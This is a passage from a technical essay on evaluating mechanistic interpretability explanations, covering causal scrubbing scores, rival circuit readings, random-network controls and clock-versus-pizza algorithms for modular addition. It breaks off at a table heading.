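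| Version | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Simple account | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Queries and keys can use the last three tokens | 76% |
| The previous-token head and three heads that look for copies of the current token run without replacements | 91% |
| Instead, for queries, those three heads act as if they always looked at the current token | 86% |
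| The previous-token head also behaves differently around certain words and punctuation | 89% |

The highest-scoring explanation isn't the best one. The version that scores 91 per cent leaves four heads untouched, so it explains little about what they do. The next version scores 86 per cent but includes a definite claim about three of them: a first-layer head gets the same information from another copy of "Democratic" as from the current one. The last version also accounts for the previous-token head often skipping over text such as parts of quotation marks, which recovers some of the lost score.

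Most of these versions only trace paths through the model. An algorithm, with a rule for each step, would probably score lower.

The score again depends heavily on the baseline. The group made the test hard to pass by using a baseline that removes only the induction heads' information. If they had used a baseline with a loss of 5, the simple account would have scored 99 per cent, because removing these heads' information entirely raises the model's loss by only 0.053.

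### Errors that cancel out

A scrubbed network can also perform well because two mistakes in the explanation offset each other. Suppose one head adds 10 to the score of the correct word, another subtracts 3, and the rest of the network adds 3. An explanation that includes only the first head gets the total right but omits the other two effects. Chan and colleagues don't expect such exact cancellation often, but a researcher could produce it by adding helpful parts to the explanation until the total matches.

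They also construct a case where the explanation supplies the missing knowledge. A model plays a game in which it is asked for a scrambled digit, 0 or 1, that it cannot work out. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model can also answer "I don't know" for 0 points, so its best policy is to guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones. If the two kinds of round are equally common, this policy averages 0.25 points per round.

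Suppose someone claims that the model gives the correct digit in hard rounds. When the correct digit is 1, scrubbing may replace the input with any other input for which the explanation predicts a 1. Half of these are hard rounds, where the model declines. The other half are easy rounds in which the model happened to guess 1, and copying that guess into the hard round earns 10 points. The average score in hard rounds rises from 0 to 5, and the overall average from 0.25 to about 2.6. The scores rise even though the model has no information about the digit, because the person choosing the replacements used the correct answers to choose them.

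An honest researcher would notice a score that far above the original. In a subtler case, the same effect could hide a real gap elsewhere in the explanation. Chan and colleagues propose having an opponent add details to the explanation and checking whether the score changes much. It would in both examples, because the opponent could point to the head that subtracts 3 or to the difference between easy and hard rounds. They had no solution for cases where the opponent wants to redraw the network's graph in a way incompatible with the original explanation.

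### How much an explanation has to explain

ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, debated how high these scores need to be. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, who had both worked on causal scrubbing, doubted that the field's results were good enough, and Neel Nanda defended them.

Nanda offered induction heads as evidence that language models have a structure people can understand. The Redwood side replied that "they do induction" explains these heads badly. They estimated that replacing the heads with code for strict induction, which continues only exact repetitions, would recover perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the loss, measured against replacing the heads' outputs with their averages. They considered this rough figure consistent with their scrubbing results.

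Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 Small that performs copy suppression, meaning that it lowers the probability of a word the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing tested this explanation on ordinary text instead of selected examples. Nanda reported that limiting the head to copy suppression preserved 77 per cent of its effect on the loss. A more specific version, which also restricted the information the head could use to decide where to look, preserved only 30 to 40 per cent. When the team sampled cases where the head helped the model most, they found mainly variants of copy suppression, so the rest of the effect may come more from details of the mechanism than from a second function.

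The Redwood side didn't regard 30 to 40 per cent as a complete explanation, and Greenblatt argued that large models would need about 99 per cent. Most of a language model's advantage over a crude baseline comes from things that much weaker models can also do, such as basic grammar. In an invented example, guessing from word frequencies has a loss of 7, an older model 2.1 and a newer one 2. The older model already achieves 4.9 points of the newer one's 5-point advantage, or 98 per cent. An explanation of the newer model with the same score might therefore cover nothing that makes it more capable or more dangerous than the old one. The dialogue gives a similar gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as an approximate figure that still needed checking.

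Nanda found this compelling but was not convinced that the threshold followed. He argued that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 probably lies in a few places where one is right and the other wrong, and that researchers could study those directly. The Redwood side liked this idea and suggested using programming problems of which GPT-4 solves 50 per cent and GPT-3.5 solves 20 per cent. They thought an explanation good enough to solve 40 per cent would be impressive. They expected this to be about as hard as reaching 98 per cent on ordinary text, because solving such problems involves so much of the model.

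Nanda also suspected that some of the lost performance comes from the replacements themselves, which can disturb the scaling of activations or remove one of two heads that normally cancel each other. The reply was that the explanation might be wrong in some important way. A loss figure alone can't distinguish between these two causes. Nanda was open to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, which might distinguish them but has its own difficulties.

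Nanda agreed that something like 99.9 per cent would be necessary if the aim is to list every feature of a model and show that none is deceptive. For other purposes, he thought explaining an important part of the model could be enough. Sam Marks gave the example in the comments of a probe that was trained to detect true statements but might in fact detect what people believe. Labelled examples can't be used to tell the two apart if people believe all the true statements. Knowing roughly which feature depends on social reasoning could be enough to choose between the two, even if most of the model remained unexplained.

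Also in the comments, John Wentworth supported the 99 per cent standard as a working rule and recommended studying whatever an explanation leaves out until little remains unexplained. Rohin Shah replied that researchers had tried this, and that a circuit has to include a large part of the model before it recovers 99 per cent. Shah wasn't convinced that useful work requires so much.

Measurements from 2026 show the same trade-off. The 286,000 neurons per token that inneratom-ai counted in the largest Gemma 3 model preserve nearly full performance, but they are a list of parts without a rule. Tigges and colleagues tested neuron descriptions that give each part a meaning, but these recovered only 73 per cent, and only for strong activations. Neither figure can be compared with the 77 per cent for copy suppression, because each has its own baseline and covers a different part of a different model.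 Barez and colleagues still see a need for standardised evaluation and propose a framework that judges explanations on five dimensions instead of one.

Nanda's expectations have changed since the dialogue. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he said he no longer hoped to fully reverse-engineer models and described mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many.

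## Ruling out rival algorithms and chance results

A high score shows that an explanation preserves a network's behaviour under some test, but a conflicting explanation might score just as high. The dog-and-cat network computes 0.8t + 0.4n − 0.6, and the rules "the fur decides" and "the nose decides" give the same answers on all 980 photographs in which fur and nose match. A researcher who initially thinks the fur rule is twice as likely as the nose rule should still think so after checking all 980, because both rules predicted every answer.

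Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could single out one value for it. Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests. They count two explanations as conflicting only if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

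### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list every possible explanation of a large network, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to make a complete list possible. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

They first tried every possible circuit, deleting the rest of the network each time, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They then started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA)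 of 100 per cent, with 159 such placements between them.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement. The circuit figures are underestimates, because the group skipped circuits that kept 70 per cent or more of the network.

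When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling after about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but increased the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000.

The group also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. Those layers had only three neurons each, so the result is weak evidence of how common the problem is in large models. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toy models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

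### Two readings of the same neurons

One conflicting pair comes from another XOR network of the same size. In one of its circuits, first-layer neurons P and Q feed into a second-layer neuron, R, and the network's answer is the opposite of R. Both P and Q become less active as more inputs are true. To read them as logic gates, a researcher chooses a cut-off for each and counts any activation above it as "true".

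| True inputs | Activation of P | Activation of Q | Reading A: cut-offs −0.003 for P, 0.693 for Q | Reading B: cut-offs 0.321 for P, 0.230 for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | above 0.321 | above 0.693 | P true, Q true | P true, Q true |
| One | −0.003 to 0.321 | 0.230 to 0.693 | P true, Q false | P false, Q true |
| Both | below −0.003 | below 0.230 | P false, Q false | P false, Q false |

In reading A, P is true unless both inputs are true, and Q is true only when neither is. R is false only when P is true and Q is false, which happens when exactly one input is true. The network outputs the opposite of R, so it computes XOR. Reading B gives the same formula with P and Q swapped. Both readings are consistent with every activation in the circuit, but they differ in what each neuron computes.

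Two of the other readings differ over how the circuit uses another second-layer neuron, S. In both, R is true when the inputs match and S is true when they differ, but the answer is the opposite of R in the first reading and a copy of S in the second. Ordinary inputs can't distinguish the two readings, because R and S always have opposite values. Changing R while keeping S fixed could, since the answer should change under the first reading and stay the same under the second.

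Some of this ambiguity arises because every variable must be either true or false. P and Q each have three levels, for zero, one or two true inputs, so a single cut-off has to merge two of them. A variable with three values would describe both neurons without conflict between A and B.

The search that started from algorithms also counted some explanations more than once. In this network, four of 56 possible formulas for XOR passed. They form two pairs, and the formulas within each pair differ only in which intermediate values are labelled "true". One pair also includes a redundant step. But even the simplest formula has two possible locations, because either of two neurons can hold the variable "at least one input is true". The published counts therefore overstate the number of real disagreements, but some remain after the duplicates are removed.

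### Alignments that can match anything

Readings A and B differ only in their cut-offs, but an alignment can be much more complicated. Distributed alignment search looks for directions in activation space, while the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible re-encoding of a layer's activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that without further restrictions, the test becomes almost uninformative.

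In the dog-and-cat network, for example, the activations (t, n) are always (0, 0) or (1, 1) on the 980 ordinary photographs, and the false rule "dog only if both are dog-like" gives the right answers. The rule normally fails when a swap produces (1, 0), because the network then answers "dog".

An unrestricted alignment can translate "dog-like fur, cat-like nose" into (0.1, 0) instead. The score is then −0.52, so the network outputs "cat" and the rule passes. The alignment can also translate "cat-like fur, dog-like nose" into (0, 0.1), which gives "cat" too. It is free to use these activations because none of the 980 photographs produces them. The rule "the nose decides" would pass in the same way.

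Sutter and colleagues prove that this works for any algorithm and any network under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has room for every variable of the algorithm, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
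- The network solves the task, so its answers match the algorithm's.

The second condition means that a layer's activations identify the input the network received. The re-encoding can store the input's identity in every new coordinate, so any coordinate can serve as any variable. Swaps then create combinations of coordinates that no input produces. There are always enough unused activations for the re-encoding to match each combination with a different one that makes the network output what the algorithm predicts, so the alignment contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers.

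The last condition means that the proof doesn't cover untrained networks, but Sutter and colleagues' experiments do. They used a reversible neural network as the alignment and trained it to make swaps succeed. In one task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. On this task, the alignment reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in a network with random weights. In a trained network, alignments along directions had worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. The reversible alignment removed this difference, so it could not show where the network holds the variables.

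The results were even stronger with Pythia, a family of language models, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The proposed algorithm for this task has a variable for the order of the names. Flexible alignments achieved a perfect IIA in untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, even though these models can't do the task.

Training may not find an alignment even when one provably exists. One algorithm for the matching task stores the first object and computes the rest in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of alignment. Sutter and colleagues suspect their alignment network was too small. In the language task, an alignment trained on one set of names had a low IIA on sentences with different names. This suggests it had partly memorised the names instead of finding a variable for their order.

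Restricting alignments to directions avoids the problem in the proof, but it assumes that the network represents its variables as directions. Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction only where there is reason to believe the assumption. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and suggest weighing an alignment's accuracy against its complexity. They also think alignments should have to work on unfamiliar inputs. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of alignments along directions rose roughly as the model got better at the task, while the most flexible alignment scored nearly 100 per cent throughout training. This favours directions, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. Even alignments along directions sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

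### Random networks as a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to predict the emotions involved. The analysis had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Even 20 independent tests on noise have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one result that passes the usual 5 per cent threshold.

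*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches can all produce plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes running the whole analysis again on B networks with the same architecture but random weights. If K of them score at least as high as the trained network, then

p = (1 + K) / (B + 1)

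A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. If none of 20 matches it, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The flexible alignments for Pythia would fail this test. If the untrained models all score 100 per cent, K equals B and p is 1, however well the trained model does.

The same paper applied the test to probes on the language model BERT. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat guessing in every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable in any layer from probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random versions only in the middle layers.

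A random network still passes on much of its input, and the words of a review are already good evidence of whether it is positive. The comparison therefore measures what training added to the information in the words, and the results don't show that BERT lacks that information. In another experiment, on Pythia-160M, probes predicted the locations of places from their names. The researchers randomised the later layers but kept the trained word representations. These representations alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38 per cent after the random layers. The trained layers preserved the information better and by the final layer clearly outperformed the random ones.

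Randomising one block tests whether a result depends on that block, while a partly trained network shows when during training the result appeared. A researcher can also shuffle the correct answers or rotate the activations at random. Both take little compute, even for large models.

An explanation that fits a trained network better than it fits random networks can still have rivals. The rule "the nose decides" matches the dog-and-cat network on 98 per cent of photographs, and few networks with random weights would match it nearly as often. To choose between this rule and one based on fur, a researcher still needs a photograph or a swap for which the two rules predict different answers.

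### One true algorithm or several

Some researchers, called realists, think that a network implements a particular algorithm and that the task is to find it. Rival algorithms don't refute this view, because the network might follow one that current tests can't single out. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that realists have the most reason to care about identifiability, since they can't claim to have found the true algorithm without ruling out the others.

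Pluralists see nothing wrong with having several explanations. Descriptions of individual neurons and of broad steps can both be correct, because they answer different questions. Méloux and colleagues add that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same observations. Pluralism works less well for readings A and B of the XOR circuit, which are incompatible answers to a single question about what P computes.

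A more practical response is to judge explanations by their usefulness. If two explanations both allow an engineer to predict and control a network, it may not matter which is true. This is reasonable as long as the network is used only in the conditions where the explanations were tested. Outside those conditions, the two may give opposite predictions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare such hidden differences to the difference between two iron filings that look and weigh the same, where only a magnet reveals that one is magnetised. An engineer can ignore the difference if the network will never be used outside the tested conditions, but should know that they are relying on this.

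### Preferring the simplest explanation

Simplicity could decide between explanations that pass the same tests. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, base their version of this idea on description length, the number of bits needed to communicate something:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

The rule "dog only if both are dog-like" is wrong about ten of the 1,000 photographs, and it takes about 78 bits to specify which ten. "The fur decides" is at least as short and needs no corrections, so it is the better explanation when judged by the total length of rule and corrections. Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on how inaccurate an explanation may be and look for the least complex one within it, rather than simply minimising that total. The explanation must also be accurate about each component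 it describes, so a simple rule that only matches the network's answers doesn't qualify as an account of its steps.

Breaking a network into simpler parts can shorten its description but leave parts that are harder for a person to understand. Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion allows this only if the description gets shorter by at least as much as the parts get harder to understand. The reduction in length depends on the network and how it is encoded, but the difficulty depends on the reader. To address this, they suggest choosing a measure of length that favours properties people find easy to understand, such as having few active parts. This relies on the conjecture that people can understand most of a capable system's important behaviour. Their theorems don't assume the conjecture, but without it a short description might still be unintelligible.

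Choosing the simplest explanation can also produce a tie or a wrong answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two activations and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Keeping just one copy and setting the other to zero preserves every answer, so there are two equally small circuits and simplicity can't decide between them. Both are also incomplete, because if a researcher sets one copy to 1 when the input is 0, the full network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only the other copy predicts 0. Only the larger circuit, with both copies, predicts the results of all such interventions. In this case, researchers need to test the circuits with interventions first and use simplicity only to choose among those that pass.

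### Whether two networks share an algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) avoid choosing an algorithm by asking whether two networks have the same explanation, even if nobody knows what it is. They define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their method makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour. It then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other network. If the two networks share an explanation, either result should be equally likely. The method converts the results into a score called congruity, which is 1 when the comparisons split evenly and 0 when each network always resembles its own variant more.

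Sun and Toneva designed six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each algorithm. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm and averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score can therefore detect partial similarity as well as exact matches.

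Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.73 between models in one family and 0.92 in the other, but only 0.13 between models from different families. This fits the earlier findings, although the families also differ in training data and design, which could make their activations less similar even if they used the same algorithm. Two of the Pythia models also resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and they can't fully explain why.

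If the method is reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that shares its algorithm. But they would need to know which parts of each network can be altered safely. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this information from published circuits.

### What to ask of a claimed algorithm

Someone reading a claim that a network follows a certain algorithm can ask for the following:

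1. **The full hypothesis.** This includes the behaviour, the inputs, the parts of the network and the kinds of alignment the researchers allowed. An IIA of 100 per cent means much more if the alignment is a fixed set of neurons than if it is a large neural network.
2. **Every algorithm they tried.** The number of failures matters because trying many candidates makes a lucky success more likely.
3. **A case where the leading rivals disagree.** It can be an unusual input or an intervention, but the researchers should state each rival's prediction before giving the result.
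4. **The same analysis on control networks.** The researchers should repeat the whole search on each one, because an alignment fitted to the trained network would naturally do worse on a random one.
5. **A test on unfamiliar inputs.** A random split of one dataset may be too easy. Sutter and colleagues' alignments did well on new sentences with familiar names and failed when the names were new.
6. **The uncertainty of the score.** Researchers usually estimate IIA from a sample of swaps and a search with a random starting point, so they should report how much it varies when they repeat both.
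7. **All the explanations that survive.** If two locations or two rules fit equally well, the paper should report both.

The wording of the claim should also match the evidence. If changing a layer's activations makes a language model refuse harmful requests, those activations affect refusal under the conditions tested. As Joshi and colleagues point out, this result doesn't show that the researchers have found the mechanism of refusal, or that the change would work the same way against a new way of bypassing the model's safeguards.

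## A worked case: arithmetic in small networks

In modular addition, a total starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 is 1, because 8 is one more than 7. The task suits interpretability research because a small network can learn it perfectly and researchers can check every possible input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a 2023 explanation of such a network as evidence that networks can learn genuine algorithms. Other researchers have since challenged the 2023 explanation's account of how the network carries out the central step.

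### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. The network scores each of the 113 possible answers. It was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113²) possible input pairs. It soon got these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times, and then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

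The proposed algorithm arranges the numbers round a circle. At frequency k, the number n sits at angle wn, where w = 2πk/113. The network then follows four steps:

1. Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them to get the position of the sum:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each candidate answer c, compute

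   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
4. Repeat this at several frequencies, add up the results for each c, and choose the c with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here when c is the right answer.

In the sum of 3 and 5 modulo 7, neighbouring numbers are 2π/7, or about 51 degrees, apart on the circle at frequency 1. Step 1 gives cosines of −0.90 and −0.22 and sines of 0.43 and −0.97. Step 2 turns these into (0.62, 0.78), which is the position of the number 1, because moving eight places around a circle of seven makes one full turn plus one place. The table shows the scores from Step 3 and the totals after adding frequency 2.

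| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to get the right answer, but adding a second increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The extra frequencies matter more for a larger modulus. Modulo 113, neighbours on the circle are about 3 degrees apart, so the right answer leads by 0.0015 at any single frequency. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

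### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

A Fourier transform breaks a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the weights that turn each input number into activations, only six of 56 possible frequencies had a substantial share, and the rest of the network used five of those. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the weights from the neurons to the scores with an error below 0.55 per cent.

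If the explanation is right, the neurons' activations along these ten directions should be proportional to cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). Those functions accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed formulas built from waves at a single frequency. A weighted sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over the five frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the final scores.

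The group then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.7, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. The small improvements in the third and fourth rows suggest that the rest of the activations slightly interfere with the calculation, but these improvements matter little because the intact network already assigns almost all its probability to the correct answer in every case.

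These results are strong evidence that the network depends on waves at five frequencies and that it ends up with the position of a + b on each circle. They are weaker evidence about how it computes that position, because another procedure could use the same circles and give the same answers without multiplying sines and cosines as in step 2.

### Following the algorithm through training

Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study grokking. At different points in training, they measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in the scores, then with those frequencies removed. The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, its loss on unseen pairs barely changed, but removing the five frequencies increasingly worsened its answers on the training pairs. It was therefore coming to rely on rotation well before its answers on unseen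 pairs improved. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, a training rule that shrinks weights helped remove the memorised answers, and the loss on unseen pairs suddenly fell.

Someone who saw only the network's answers would have missed the change in the middle period. But the researchers had to take the five frequencies from the finished network, so this method couldn't have predicted when the improvement would come. Barez and colleagues describe later work that explained grokking as a competition between memorisation and the general solution. That work correctly predicted that a network can lose the general solution after learning it, or learn it only partially.

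*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) argues that networks develop the structure of an algorithm before they learn to generalise. It examines networks without attention, whose input weights looked more like square waves, jumping between two values, than smooth sines. The output's shift equalled the sum of the two inputs' shifts, as modular addition requires. This pattern largely survived even when the training data contained so many wrong answers that the networks never learned to generalise. Idealised networks built from the measured shifts were right 95.8 per cent of the time, while the trained ones were right 0.40 per cent of the time.

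The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. The networks evidently contained traces of it, because the shifts come from the trained weights. But the researchers supplied the clean waves and the rule for using them. The resulting model is right 95.8 per cent of the time, while the network is nearly always wrong, so the model describes the network poorly.

Researchers also disagree about how well they understand where the waves come from. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) argues that a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it uses. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that earlier analyses assumed waves were relevant from the outset, so they didn't fully explain why training produces them at all.

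### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a different algorithm in networks trained to add modulo 59. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock, because it adds angles, and called the new one the pizza. The pizza algorithm averages the two numbers' positions on the circle, which gives a point inside it.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the average lies on the line from the centre towards 4, at 0.62 of the distance to the edge. All other pairs whose sum is 1 modulo 7 have their average on the same line, though some are on the opposite side of the centre. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the average is on and ignoring the side. This requires only absolute values, which two neurons can compute by replacing negative numbers with zero:

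|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The pizza has a weakness that the clock lacks. When two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre, where the lines are hard to tell apart. Its score for candidate c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

whereas the clock's score is cos(w(a+b−c)) alone. The table compares their scores for the right answer, 1, at frequency 1.

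| Sum modulo 7 | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Both procedures choose 1 every time, so accuracy can't distinguish them, but their scores can, because only the pizza's scores depend on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score varied among pairs with the same difference, divided by how much it varied among all pairs. This ratio should be low for a pizza. It was 0.17 for a transformer that always attended equally to both numbers, and 0.85 for an ordinary transformer.

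They also compared how the scores responded to small changes in the position of each number. A pizza uses only the average, so moving either number in the same way should have the same effect. The responses to the two numbers were 99 per cent similar in the equal-attention network, compared with 33 per cent in the ordinary one. When the two measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues rely on the first to identify a pizza and use the second only to rule out a clock.

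In the equal-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores after the group isolated a single circle. The clock formula explained 75 per cent, but this is weak evidence for a clock, because the formula would explain about 80 per cent of the variation even in a perfect pizza's scores. The 95 per cent that Nanda and colleagues reported is well above 80, which counts against a pure pizza in their network.

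Isolating one circle cut the equal-attention network's accuracy to 33 per cent, with failures at the distances where the pizza algorithm works poorly. Keeping three circles raised it to 91 per cent. Numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another, so one circle can work where another fails.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention settings between these two extremes. Stronger attention favoured clocks, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch from pizzas to clocks. Both algorithms arrange the numbers in circles, but by a strict measure only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers did so, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the group left for later study.

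### Whether the clock exists

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the ordinary transformer never used the clock algorithm. They examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples, looking at the inputs to groups of neurons with the same frequency. The clock algorithm would place every pair of numbers on the edge of a circle, but in both networks the pairs filled a disc, as averaging would produce, and two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. The neurons in both also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered a sign of the pizza algorithm. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed a similar pattern.

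This weakens the claim that attention does the multiplication in step 2, but the sum of cosines can still be a good description of the final scores. Both sets of measurements may be right, because Zhong and colleagues measured how the scores behave, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured what enters the neurons. Two networks could start from the same disc and differ in how well their later steps compensate for distance. Whether they would then be running the same algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm has to include.

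McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a single description that covers both the clock and pizza algorithms. It draws on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the candidate common to all the sets. The sets are only approximate, because a prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors.

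This account predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for clocks, pizzas and networks without attention. By their formula, four random frequencies are enough modulo 113 for at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every other candidate by more than a tenth of the maximum score. This is close to the five Nanda and colleagues found. However, the description covers so many networks partly because it doesn't specify how a network computes its sets, which is what the dispute over clocks and pizzas was about.

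### Combining permutations

A similar disagreement arose over networks that combine permutations, which are reorderings of a list. There are 120 ways to reorder five items, and doing two in a row always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group. Modular addition is a simpler group, in which each number stands for a rotation.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the rotation algorithm to groups. They proposed that a network assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation a, chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. Mathematicians call this set of matrices a representation. The score for candidate c is then

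trace(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal and c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. The score is highest when c is the combination of a and b. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the earlier algorithm is a special case.

In a network trained on five items, two representations explained 85 per cent of the variation in the scores. Removing the part of the neurons' activations that matched the more important product matrix raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, even though that part made up only 11 per cent of the variation in those neurons. Another 12 per cent of the variation was unexplained, and Chughtai and colleagues found that removing it did no harm.

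Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment but found that nearly all the neurons sorted permutations into cosets, which are sets such as "all reorderings that move the item in place 5 to place 1". They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number.

Suppose a neuron has to recognise when two permutations, applied in turn, move the item in place 5 to place 1. The first moves that item to some place k, and the second moves whatever is in some place j to place 1, so the item ends up in place 1 only if j and k are equal. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on k, and the negative of the number for the same place depending on j, so the total is zero exactly when j and k match. Other neurons test other moves, and 25 such tests are enough to identify any of the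 120 permutations of five items.

A neuron that replaces negative totals with zero gives the same output for a negative total as for a match. The network therefore needs more neurons with the signs reversed. If this is right, a neuron that used the absolute value instead would work better. Stander and colleagues tested this and several other predictions on 128 networks.

| Change | Average accuracy | Average loss |
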